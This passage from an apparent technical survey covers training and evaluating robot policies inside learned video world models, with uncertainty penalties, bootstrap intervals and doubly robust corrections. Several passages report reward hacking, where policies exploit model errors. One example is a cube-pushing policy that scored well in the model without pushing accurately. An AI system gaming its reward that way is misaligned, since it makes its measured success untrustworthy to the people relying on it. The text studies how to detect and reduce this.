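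*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to video. The policy and the video model take at most two turns from each recorded observation. A separate value model scores the robot's progress in each generated image, and the average improvement over the starting image becomes the training signal. Across three two-armed tasks (sorting bricks on a moving belt, packing a backpack and closing a box), the average real success rate was 88 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a policy trained only on demonstrations. *RISE* avoids predicting final success because that would require simulating the entire task, which Yang and colleagues believe most generative world models cannot do reliably.

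An evaluator can't stop after two turns and rely on a value model like RISE's, which was trained on recorded attempts by people and earlier policies. Such a model can help decide which of two short movements is more promising, but it does not give the probability that a new policy will finish the task after either movement.

*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion for training. It argues that short predictions make accurate rewards hard to define and encourage reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task. WMPO therefore generates complete attempts and rewards only success. A policy can still exploit either method, by learning to get high scores from the value model partway through a task in RISE, or by learning to use errors that build up over a long generated video in WMPO.

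### Training on complete generated attempts

WMPO first trains its video model on Open X-Embodiment, then on real attempts by the policy it will improve. Zhu and colleagues added the second stage because a model trained on successful demonstrations cannot show failures. GRPO then trains the policy on attempts generated by the video model. WMPO omits the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy. This saves memory and encourages new behaviour, but it also removes a restraint on exploiting the video model's errors.

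On four simulated tasks, WMPO raised the average success rate from 33.6 to 47.1 per cent with 128 recorded attempts, and to 57.6 per cent with 1,280. The best method without a world model reached 37.3 and 42.4 per cent with the same numbers of attempts. On a real robot that had to fit a square onto a stick with 5 millimetres of clearance, the success rate rose from 53 to 70 per cent. That is five more successes in 30 trials, which could be due to chance.

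Zhu and colleagues say their success judge mitigates reward hacking, because it scored above 0.95 on a measure that combines missed and false successes. But even a perfect judge would reward a grasp that holds only in the generated video.

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) focus on such near misses. For each new task, they collect roughly 50 successful attempts and 50 that narrowly fail, and train the video model to predict success along with the frames. On three tasks, the generated video showed the correct outcome for 90 to 92 per cent of recorded action sequences. Without near misses in the training data, the share fell to between 54 and 66 per cent.

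They then alternated between training the policy and retraining the model. After training a policy inside the model, they ran it on the robot, added its successes and near misses to the data, and retrained the model on the expanded data. They then trained a new policy from the original starting point inside the improved model. The table gives the number of successes in 30 real trials.

| Task | Before training | After the first round | After the second round |
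|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The total gain, from 12 to 31 successes in 60 trials, is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The second round's gain of eight successes is less certain.

The cube task also shows a policy exploiting the model. After the first round, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube because the model did not accurately predict the result, a behavior Liu and colleagues call reward hacking. Once the model had trained on the first policy's real attempts, the next policy pushed more precisely. Retraining had fixed the error that the first policy exploited, but a new policy may find others, which is a reason to keep repeating the loop.

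In simulation, Liu and colleagues could compare training in the video model with training in the simulator. On six LIBERO tasks, training in the video model raised the average success rate from 82.9 to 95.7 per cent. Training in the simulator reached 98.6 per cent, averaged over the three full suites from which the six tasks came. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, but it suggests that the video model's errors lowered the policy's success rate only slightly here. Liu and colleagues left out the LIBERO suite with the longest tasks because the video deteriorates badly after about 300 frames.

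### VLAW

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, also alternate between improving a policy and a video model, but they train the policy by imitation. The robot stacks blocks, opens a book, wipes marks off a whiteboard, scoops snacks into a bowl and draws a circle. The initial policy is π₀.₅, a vision-language-action policy, after further training on 25 demonstrations for each of these five kinds of task. One round then proceeds as follows:

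1. Run the policy on the real robot 50 times per kind of task and label each attempt as a success or failure.
2. Train Ctrl-World further on these attempts, mixed with its original DROID recordings. In the first round, also train the success judge on the labels.
3. Run the policy inside Ctrl-World to generate 500 attempts per kind of task.
4. Keep the attempts that the judge marks as successful.
5. Train the policy to imitate these and the successful real attempts.

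To check whether the model was too optimistic, Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions in 50 clips that involved contact with objects. The real interactions had succeeded in 30 clips and failed in 20. They compared a model trained further only on expert demonstrations with one also trained on the policy's own attempts.

| Further training data | Real successes shown as successes (of 30) | Real failures shown as successes (of 20) |
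|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 | 11 |
| Demonstrations and the policy's attempts | 26 | 1 |

The expert-only model showed success in 78 per cent of the clips, although the real rate was 60 per cent. The model trained with failures showed it in 54 per cent, which was slightly too low. That model also had more training data, so the test does not isolate the effect of the failures. But a general improvement from more data would not explain why it showed far fewer false successes and no more true ones.

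These errors matter a great deal when the policy learns from generated successes. The initial policy succeeded in 46 per cent of its real attempts. If the rates in the table applied to whole attempts and the judge made no mistakes, only 59 per cent of the successes generated with the expert-only model would have worked on the robot, compared with 94 per cent for the retrained model. For drawing a circle, where the initial policy succeeded 22 per cent of the time, the shares would be 32 and 83 per cent.

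The judge can also accept bad examples. When it answered yes or no directly, it accepted 8 of 18 failed attempts in a hand-labelled sample. Guo and colleagues therefore accept an attempt only if the judge assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold rejects some real successes, but the policy has many generated attempts to learn from, and a false success does more harm than a missed one.

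The next table gives real success rates averaged over the five kinds of task, with 250 trials for each figure. The comparison method uses no world model. It gets the same number of real attempts but imitates only the successful ones.

| | Initial policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes only | 46.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| VLAW | 46.0% | 74.4% | 86.8% |

VLAW's total gain is 40.8 percentage points (the abstract gives 39.2). Imitating real successes alone accounts for 29.2 of these points, so the generated attempts added 11.6, which is more than three times the standard error of that difference. In a separate test on drawing, halving the generated attempts made the policy worse, as did removing the real attempts from the policy's training.

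### Real gains and imagined gains

WMPO, World-VLA-Loop and VLAW all raised real success rates, so exploitation did not cancel out the benefit of training inside the model. These gains do not show how much the policies exploited the model. A policy that improves from 46 to 87 per cent on the robot could have reached 90 or 99 per cent in the model, and the model would be a much less trustworthy evaluator if the figure were 99.

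Measuring exploitation requires success rates in the model and in the real environment, both before and after training. A model that overrates the policy by 18 percentage points both times is merely optimistic, but if the gap grows from 18 to 40 points, training has exploited the model. WMPO and VLAW do not report success rates inside the model in their main results. Liu and colleagues plot the rate inside the model during training for their two real tasks and report the robot's results separately, but they do not analyse the gap. Exploitation was therefore observed in their cube-pushing policy, but its size was not measured. In the other two studies, the model's known errors suggest only that exploitation is possible. Ha and Schmidhuber still provide the clearest measured gap, in a much smaller model of a game.

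The missing measurement would take fairly few real trials. With 100 before training and 100 after, and enough generated rollouts to make their sampling error negligible, the change in the gap would have a standard error of at most 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect growth of about 15 points.

### Testing the chosen policy outside the model

A laboratory should not use the model that selected or trained a policy as its only evidence that the policy works. It can score the policy with a separate evaluator or run new trials on the robot.

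A separate evaluator helps to the extent that its errors differ from the original model's. In the example with 20 policies, the model's errors inflated the winner's score by 0.09. If a second model's errors are the same size and have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, it will still overrate the winner by about 0.045. The correlation may be much higher if both models were trained on the same successful demonstrations, because both lack examples of failure. Replacing only the judge does not correct any errors in the video.

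The computation required depends on how much of the second model the laboratory has to train. Liu and colleagues adapt a pretrained model to a new task in about four hours on eight H100 processors, or 32 processor-hours. Yang and colleagues spent about seven days on 16 H100s for general robot training and three days on eight H100s for task-specific training, or almost 3,300 processor-hours in total. Using the same general training for both evaluators would avoid most of that computation, but any errors from that training would affect both.

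Real trials avoid the model's errors. With 100 trials, a success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05. At three minutes per trial, including the reset, 100 trials take five hours of robot and operator time. Testing five finalists this way takes 25 hours, and the optimizer's curse still applies to the results. If the five are equally good, the one with the highest measured success rate will appear about 0.06 better than it is, so an unbiased estimate for the winner requires another set of trials.

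VLAW does some of this testing without extra work, because the 50 attempts per kind of task at the start of a round measure the current policy before they become training data. Once the video model has trained on these attempts, they are no longer an independent test of it, so a laboratory that wants to use the model as an evaluator has to set aside other trials.

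## Rollouts that carry the model's uncertainty

Policies can most easily exploit a model where the model has little data, but its rollouts look just as convincing there as elsewhere. In the packing example, nothing in the rollouts showed that the model's jam rate came from only four fast steps. A more useful evaluator would also show how much its estimate might have changed with a different log.

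There are two kinds of uncertainty about the belt. Even someone who knew the exact jam rate could not predict whether the next fast step will cause a jam. This randomness in the environment is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data does not reduce it. The laboratory also doesn't know whether the jam rate is 25 or 40 per cent. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more logged fast steps would reduce. More rollouts average out the randomness but don't reduce the epistemic uncertainty.

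### One rollout through several models

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, use an ensemble of neural networks to separate randomness from epistemic uncertainty. In their method, PETS, each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state, and the variance represents randomness. Each network trains on its own sample of the log, drawn with replacement and as large as the log itself, so some transitions appear several times and others not at all. The networks learn nearly the same predictions where the log has many examples but extrapolate differently where it has few, so their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. A single network's variance can't measure it because, as Chua and colleagues note, that variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data.

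Take the earlier task in which ten steps must all succeed, each with probability 0.9. Suppose that five networks put the probability for each step at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. PETS sends 20 simulated copies of the robot, called particles, through the networks:

1. Place all 20 particles in the start state and assign four to each network.
2. Choose an action for each particle. PETS tries out a planned sequence of actions, while an evaluator would use the target policy.
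3. Let each particle's own network draw its next state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tenth step, then add up each particle's rewards.
5. Average the totals separately for each network and compare the averages.

With many particles per network, the five estimates of the success probability would be 0.11, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 1.00. The variance of the particles' totals splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathbb E_b\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid b)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_b\big(\mathbb E[R\mid b]\big)$$

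Here $b$ is the network. The first term is the variance among particles that share a network, which represents randomness. The second is the variance between the networks' averages, which represents epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the second term is 0.103 of the total 0.248, so the networks' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.32, which extra rollouts do not reduce.

This separation requires each particle to stay with one network. Chua and colleagues also tried a version in which every particle draws a new network at each step. In the example, each particle would then succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and there would be no groups to compare. Keeping the assignment fixed is more realistic for an evaluator, since a network that has learned the wrong slip rate uses it at every step.

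Four particles per network are too few for policy evaluation, because the average of four successes or failures can have a standard error of 0.25. PETS can use so few because it only compares candidate actions and replans after every step.

On four simulated control tasks, ensembles of probabilistic networks performed best in all but the simplest, and single networks without a variance output performed worst. The choice of model mattered more than the way particles moved through the networks. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) points out that PETS averages over all particles and networks when it predicts, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty again. It proposes using dropout instead of an ensemble, which means switching off random parts of one network at each prediction. The differences between the resulting predictions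 measure epistemic uncertainty.

### Penalties for unfamiliar states

Researchers first used these measures mainly to train policies. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, discourage model exploitation by subtracting a penalty from the reward at every generated step:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The function $u$ has to be at least as large as the model's one-step error, and λ converts that error into an error in value. If $u$ bounds the total variation distance and rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then $\lambda=\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough to guarantee a lower bound on the true value:

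$$V^\pi\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The proof resembles the simulation lemma's, but swaps the roles of the model and the real environment. The model produces the states, and the policy's real value function weights the errors. Nobody knows that value function, so the bound uses its largest possible size. A laboratory can therefore compute the right-hand side from generated rollouts alone.

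A guarantee for training follows in two steps. Let $U(\pi)$ be the expected total penalty for policy π in the model. The penalised value can't exceed the true value, but it can be up to $2U(\pi)$ lower, because the model may underestimate the policy by $U(\pi)$ and the method then subtracts the same amount again. The policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised value therefore satisfies

$$V^{\hat\pi}\ \ge\ V^\pi-2U(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

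The penalty should be small for the behaviour policy because the model was trained on the states that policy visits. The trained policy should therefore be nearly as good as the behaviour policy, or better.

The true one-step error is unknown, so MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any network in its ensemble predicts and leaves λ for the user to tune. Yu, Thomas and colleagues say that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, but average scores were higher with the penalty than without it on 11 of 12 standard data sets. In a harder test, the logged data came from a simulated cheetah running, and the new reward was for jumping as well as running. The best logged attempt earned 1,809, while training without the penalty averaged 2,971 and MOPO averaged 4,017.

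*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) ends the rollout instead of reducing the reward. If the predictions of any two of its four networks differ by more than a threshold, the rollout moves to a halt state, where it receives the lowest possible reward from then on. MOPO's policies can pass through an unfamiliar state with a reduced reward and return to familiar ones, but a MOReL rollout can't leave the halt state.

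Kidambi and colleagues bound the resulting value from both sides. It can exceed the true value only through errors in the starting states and in the predictions for familiar states. It can fall below the true value by the same amounts plus

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where $T$ is the step at which the policy first reaches an unfamiliar state in the real environment. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and $T$ always equal to 50, this extra term is 121, on a scale that runs from −100 to 100. The actual gap was much smaller in their experiments. As the policy trained, its pessimistic value followed its true value closely and never exceeded it by much. Without the halt rule, performance in three of the four tasks could drop quickly after a few hundred updates.

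Penalizing epistemic uncertainty has also worked on physical robots, including a four-legged robot and a humanoid with policies trained entirely on logged data. The model in that work predicts the robot's state instead of video.

### A safe value is not an accurate one

Pessimism suits training because the aim is to find a policy that will work. It may cause the laboratory to miss a better policy, but it also reduces the chance of choosing one that works only in the model. But an evaluator has to estimate the value of whatever policy it receives, and pessimism makes that estimate too low.

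Suppose two policies lift mugs. In 30 per cent of policy A's attempts, the mug hangs at an angle that rarely appears in the log. Half of those attempts actually succeed, as do 90 per cent of A's other attempts. Policy B never reaches such a state and succeeds in 70 per cent of its attempts. The model is accurate in all familiar states. The table shows what happens if the evaluator ends a rollout when it reaches an unfamiliar state and counts it either as a failure, as a success-or-failure version of MOReL would, or as a success.

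| | True success rate | Ended rollouts count as failures | Ended rollouts count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Policy B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The pessimistic estimate for A is 0.15 too low, and it ranks B first even though A is better. A laboratory that can't run any trials could still reasonably choose B, because A's true rate could have been as low as 0.63. But reporting 0.63 as A's success rate would be misleading. The two columns together give a range for A of 0.63 to 0.93, which contains the true rate and shows how much the estimate depends on unfamiliar states.

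The evaluator should report a lower bound when a policy has to clear a minimum and deploying a bad policy does much more harm than delaying a good one. If the minimum is 0.60, both policies pass. If it is 0.65, A does not pass, but only because the evidence is too weak to approve it, so the laboratory should test A on the robot rather than reject it. For ranking policies or tracking progress, the evaluator should report a central estimate with both ends of the range, because the lower end also penalises a policy for being unfamiliar.

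Strict penalties are often too large to be useful on long tasks, because they add up at each step, as errors do in the simulation lemma. With a one-step error of 0.005, they total 1.1 over 220 steps, which puts the lower bound on any success probability below zero. MOPO avoids this by tuning λ, but the penalised value is then no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

### Refitting the model to resampled logs

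Statisticians have a general method for measuring how much an estimate depends on the particular data collected, called the bootstrap. Josiah Hanna, Peter Stone and Scott Niekum apply it to learned models in *Bootstrapping with Models*:

1. From a log of $n$ trajectories, draw $n$ with replacement.
2. Fit a new model to the resampled log.
3. Run the target policy in that model and record its estimated value.
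4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, 2,000 times in their experiments.
5. Sort the estimates and take the 100th lowest as a 95 per cent lower bound.

They resample whole trajectories because the steps within one attempt depend on one another. In the packing example, we can resample each row of the table separately. About 32 per cent of the resampled logs contain no jam after fast work and give a value of 6 parts. Others contain two or three jams and give values between 2.6 and 4.5. The lower bound is 3.5 parts, which is below the true value of 4.32.

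Hanna, Stone and Niekum tested the method on two tasks where they could find the true value by running the target policy a million times. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. In CliffWorld, a moving point has to get past cliffs to reach a goal. For each log size, they collected 400 separate logs in Mountain Car and 100 in CliffWorld, then counted how often the lower bound was above the true value, which should happen about 5 per cent of the time with a 95 per cent bound. The error rate was close to 5 per cent in CliffWorld and well below it in Mountain Car, although it could exceed 5 per cent with only two trajectories. The method also gave tighter bounds than importance sampling, using less data.

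The low error rate in Mountain Car probably comes in part from a pessimistic assumption. If the log did not contain an action in some state, the fitted model left the car where it was. This made the target policy look slower than it was, so the lower bound was conservative.

CliffWorld also shows that the bootstrap misses error caused by the wrong kind of model. Its dynamics are linear, and models fitted by linear regression soon gave good bounds. Hanna, Stone and Niekum also fitted models that contained the square and cube of each variable but not the variable itself. No amount of data could make these models correct, and the bound settled at a value that was too low. That error happened to be on the safe side, but if the models had overestimated the policy's value, the bound could have settled above the true value.

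Resampling can't reveal this kind of bias because every refitted model has the same fault. In the earlier teaching example, the model that leaves out forgetting predicts 40 per cent for the first schedule, while the true rate is 31 per cent. With results from 10,000 pupils, a 95 per cent bootstrap interval would run from about 39 to 41 per cent. More pupils would narrow the interval without moving it towards 31.

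*Bootstrapping with Models* recommends a doubly robust estimator when a laboratory doubts its model. That estimator needs action probabilities, which robot logs usually lack, so bootstrapping a model may be the only way to get an interval. The stated confidence applies to a single policy chosen in advance. If a laboratory computes 95 per cent lower bounds for 20 policies, it should expect about one bound to be too high, and choosing the policy with the highest bound makes the laboratory more likely to pick the one whose bound is wrong.

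### How well uncertainty tracks model error

A penalty based on disagreement is useful only if disagreement is large where the model is wrong. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked this in two simulated locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In one test, they fitted models to one log and evaluated them on logs from other policies. In the other, they trained policies inside the models without a penalty and selected the five whose value the model overrated most. They let these policies generate rollouts, then loaded each state and action into the simulator to see what should have happened next.

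The table gives the rank correlation between each uncertainty measure and the model's true prediction error. The third measure combines the networks' predicted variances with the differences between their predicted means.

| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
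| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Combined standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The combined measure had the highest rank correlation throughout, though the first three are close. All three did noticeably worse on exploiting policies in HalfCheetah, which is the case a penalty is meant to handle. MOPO's measure may do as well as it does because the simulator's dynamics are not random, so any variance a network predicts comes from its own imperfect fit. In a task where grasps slip at random, the measure would also penalise that randomness.

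Even a perfect rank correlation would not make these measures suitable for a guaranteed bound. MOPO's guarantee requires a measure at least as large as the error, and a measure that is always ten times too small would still rank the errors correctly. Lu and colleagues also found that the successful measures followed prediction error more closely than distance from the data, and could be low far from any logged example. Low values there are appropriate when the model generalises well, so low disagreement does not show that the log covers a state.

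In their experiments, longer rollouts with larger penalties usually improved the trained policies, contrary to the advice to keep rollouts short. Anya Sims and colleagues (2024) found another problem with short rollouts, the edge-of-reach problem. Methods such as MOPO use short rollouts that end with a learned value, like those of Janner and colleagues. Some states appear only at the last step of a rollout. Training uses the values of these states as targets for earlier states but never corrects them, so an overestimate can spread to those earlier states.

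Existing methods failed completely when Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, even though this should have made training easier. They conclude that the penalties had mainly suppressed overestimates at these last states rather than guarding against model error. Good results from penalised training are therefore weak evidence that an uncertainty measure detects model error, and the direct comparison by Lu and colleagues is more informative. A video evaluator that generates whole attempts and judges the outcome doesn't use a learned value at the end of its rollouts, so it avoids the edge-of-reach problem.

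Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *VIPO*, question MOPO's uncertainty estimates more directly. When they removed more and more data from the log, the estimates did not rise as they should have. VIPO adds a second check on the model during training. It learns the behaviour policy's value function once directly from the log, $V_d$, and once from the model, $V_m$, and penalises the difference at the start states:

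$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\hat p(s',r\mid s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{s_0}\big[(V_d(s_0)-V_m(s_0))^2\big]$$

VIPO's uncertainty rose as data was removed, and Chen, Yan and colleagues report the best results so far on most tasks in two benchmarks. The added term is limited for policy evaluation because it compares values only for the behaviour policy. A model can get that policy's value right and still misjudge others, like the earlier model that drew mugs without handles. The value $V_d$ also comes from a limited log, so the added term can make even a correct model less accurate by fitting it to an error in $V_d$.

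### What an ensemble of video models would cost

Training uses the most compute. Yang and colleagues' video model took almost 3,300 processor-hours to train, so training five separately would take about 16,300. Sharing the general robot training and repeating only the task-specific stage would reduce the total to about 5,600. The four-hour adaptation that Liu and colleagues use would take only 160 processor-hours for five models, if the laboratory already had a pretrained model.

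Using several models does not have to require more video, because a laboratory can divide the same number of rollouts among them. Jeon and colleagues generated about 520 rollouts per policy. With five models, each would generate about 104, and the policy's success rate under each model would have a standard error of at most 0.05.

Five models can reveal a large disagreement, but they can't support a 95 per cent bound. If the true value behaved like one more draw from the same distribution as the five estimates, it would fall below the lowest of them one time in six. Reducing that to one time in 20 takes 19 models, or about 600 processor-hours with the kind of adaptation that needs the least compute. That is feasible, but 19 models adapted from one pretrained model share its errors. If their data contain almost no missed grasps, their agreement would be misleading. An ensemble of small output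 networks on top of one large shared network would need even less compute, but its members would share even more errors.

The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists training and generation costs among the main obstacles to using video models in robotics. It also describes hallucinations, in which objects appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways. A measure of uncertainty could help identify such video before a judge scores it.

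The variation among videos generated from one model with different starting noise reflects only the randomness the model has learned, as the variance output does in PETS. It doesn't show whether the model has learned the right rates, though measuring it may take less compute. A video model trained without any examples of missed grasps may show a firm hold in 100 videos out of 100, and the lack of variation would look like certainty.

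In 2025, Zhiting Mei, Ola Shorinwa and Anirudha Majumdar trained a video model to output a confidence for each small region of a generated frame. Their training objective rewards calibration, so regions with a stated confidence of 80 per cent should be accurate about 80 per cent of the time. They tested the method on Bridge and DROID recordings and reported calibrated estimates on familiar data and useful warnings on unfamiliar data. The method avoids the extra computation of an ensemble.

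These confidences do not yet give an interval for a success rate. A frame can be accurate in 99 per cent of its regions but wrong where the gripper meets the mug. Calibration on recorded actions may also fail when a new policy chooses the actions. An evaluator could still use the confidences much as MOReL uses disagreement, ending a rollout when confidence drops around the gripper or the object. Counting those rollouts first as failures and then as successes would give a range for the success rate.

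No video evaluator appears to report an interval that includes the model's own error, except by using new real trials. Quevedo and colleagues' standard errors for WorldGym on LIBERO come from rollouts in a single trained model. For OpenVLA with the least added noise, these standard errors give a 95 per cent interval from about 0.21 to 0.79, which excludes the actual success rate of 0.09.

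## Correcting a model's estimate with real trials

Real outcomes for the noisy version of OpenVLA could have shown how far off WorldGym's estimate was. An evaluator can use real data to estimate the model's error, then correct the model's estimate by that amount. The data can come from an existing log, which the evaluator has to reweight because another policy chose the actions. They can also come from new trials of the target policy, which take robot time but need no reweighting.

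### The doubly robust estimator

Suppose a robot can grasp a mug by the rim or the handle. The behaviour policy chose the handle 20 per cent of the time, and the target policy always chooses it. The model predicts that handle grasps succeed 90 per cent of the time, but the true rate is 60 per cent. The log contains 100 grasps, 20 of them by the handle, and 12 of those succeeded.

For each logged grasp, the doubly robust estimator starts with the model's value and adds a weighted prediction error:

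$$\hat V(s)+\rho\,\big(r-\hat Q(s,a)\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}$$

$\hat Q(s,a)$ is the model's prediction for the logged action, and $\hat V(s)$ is its average prediction over the target policy's actions. The ratio ρ is 1/0.2 = 5 for a handle grasp and 0 for a rim grasp. The model predicts 18 successes among the 20 handle grasps, 6 more than occurred. The average over the log is therefore 0.9 − 5 × 6/100 = 0.6, which is the true rate.

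The estimator is called doubly robust because it needs only the ratio or the model to be right. If the laboratory wrongly believes that the behaviour policy chose the handle 40 per cent of the time, the ratio is 2.5, the correction is half as large, and the estimate is 0.75. But if the model correctly predicts a rate of 0.6, its total prediction error is zero, so the correction is zero even with the wrong ratio.

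Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this formula from single decisions to whole trajectories:

1. Split the log in two and fit a model to one half.
2. Use the model to compute $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ for the target policy.
3. Take a trajectory from the other half and set $D_H=0$ after its last step.
4. Work backwards to the first step with the formula below.
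5. Average $D_0$ over the trajectories in that half.

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

If the action probabilities are right, the model's two terms cancel on average over the behaviour policy's actions, however wrong the model is:

$$\sum_a\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}\,\hat Q(s,a)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)=\hat V(s)$$

This leaves importance sampling of the real rewards, which is unbiased. If the model's values are right instead, the reward at the last step equals $\hat Q$ on average after any action. The bracket then averages to zero whatever ratio multiplies it, so $D_{H-1}$ is correct on average. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

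The model has to be fitted to different trajectories from the ones used to correct it, because it would look too accurate on those it was fitted to. To avoid wasting half the log, Jiang and Li fit a second model to the other half, so that each half corrects the model fitted to the other. If the laboratory has to estimate the action probabilities as well as the values, the estimator is unbiased only in the limit of a large log.

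A good model also reduces the variance, because the weights then multiply small prediction errors instead of whole rewards. Jiang and Li tested their estimator in Mountain Car, using 5,000 attempts by a policy that acted at random. With a suitable split of the log, it was more accurate than importance sampling for all four target policies. In a sailing task, a weighted form of importance sampling was as accurate as their estimator for two of the four target policies. Even with a perfect model, the weights still multiply the randomness of the environment. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can avoid the resulting variance without stronger assumptions about the environment.

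### Blending the model with reweighted data

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a weighted doubly robust estimator. It divides each importance weight by the sum of the weights at that step, which adds a little bias but reduces variance. In their experiments, it always had a lower mean squared error than the other estimators that used importance weights, but a purely model-based estimate sometimes did better. In the ModelWin task, the fitted model quickly became correct, and the weights only added noise. In ModelFail, the model converged to the wrong dynamics, so its error stopped shrinking while the weighted estimator's kept falling.

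Their second estimator, MAGIC, blends the two approaches. It computes several estimates, each of which uses reweighted data up to some step $j$ and the model after that. Small values of $j$ give more bias, and large values give more variance. MAGIC then averages the estimates with non-negative weights $x$ that add up to 1, chosen to minimise the estimated mean squared error:

$$\min_x\ x^\top\big(\hat\Omega+\hat b\,\hat b^\top\big)\,x$$

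$\hat\Omega$ contains the variances and covariances of the estimates, and $\hat b$ contains their biases. Suppose the model's estimate has a bias of 0.10 and almost no variance, while the reweighted estimate has no bias and a standard deviation of 0.20. The best blend gives the reweighted estimate a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. With 16 times as much data, its standard deviation falls to 0.05 and its weight rises to 0.8.

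The biases are unknown because calculating them would require the true value. MAGIC computes a confidence interval from the reweighted data and uses each estimate's distance from this interval as an estimate of its bias. With little data, the interval is wide, most estimates lie inside it, and MAGIC gives more weight to the model's estimate. As the log grows, the interval narrows and a biased model's estimate falls outside it.

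MAGIC usually matched or beat the better of the two estimates it combines, although it was slightly worse than the model in the ModelWin task. It did best in the Hybrid task, where the model was wrong early in each trajectory because the state was only partly observable, but accurate later. A version that could only mix the two complete estimates did relatively poorly there.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-Policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* that MAGIC's trade-off depends on the unknown true value. They instead choose the switching step by minimising a bound on the error, and they keep the weights between 0.9 and 1.1.

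### Why robot logs rarely support reweighting

Robot logs usually lack the action probabilities that these estimators need. Deng and colleagues add that the probabilities can vary between recordings when a data set combines several sources. Jin and colleagues fit a behaviour policy to the log when the real one is unavailable, but small errors in the fit multiply across steps. If every estimated ratio is 1 per cent too high, the weight is about 9 times too large after 220 steps and 177 times too large after 520.

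Even with exact probabilities, the weights can grow so large over hundreds of steps that a few trajectories determine the estimate. Clipping or normalising the weights limits this growth but introduces bias, and the estimate then depends more on the model that the real trials were meant to correct.

Density ratios avoid the long product. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines them with a value function, and the result can be accurate if either one is. Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, use a simulator to make the ratio easier to learn:

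$$\frac{d^\pi_{\text{real}}}{d^{\mathcal D}}=\frac{d^\pi_{\text{sim}}}{d^{\mathcal D}}\cdot\frac{d^\pi_{\text{real}}}{d^\pi_{\text{sim}}}$$

The left side is the coverage ratio, and $d^\pi_{\text{sim}}$ counts the target policy's visits in the simulator instead of the real environment. The laboratory can run the policy in the simulator, so it can learn the first factor directly from samples. The second factor is close to 1 if the simulator is good. For a Kinova robot arm, this method reduced the mean squared error by about 60 per cent compared with the simulator alone. But extending the method to video would require learning density ratios over images.

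### Paired trials

If the laboratory can run the target policy on the robot a few times, it no longer needs action probabilities. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small set of measured outcomes with a large set of machine-learning predictions. The resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the system that makes the predictions. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed this in independent tests, where an earlier method for the same problem failed.

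Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the idea to robots under the name SureSim. They run the policy in a simulator from many starts, and on the robot from a random selection of them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat V=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j}_{\text{simulated trials}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

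$Y_i$ is the real outcome from start $i$, and $f_i$ is the simulated outcome from the same start. The $N$ additional starts have only simulated outcomes.

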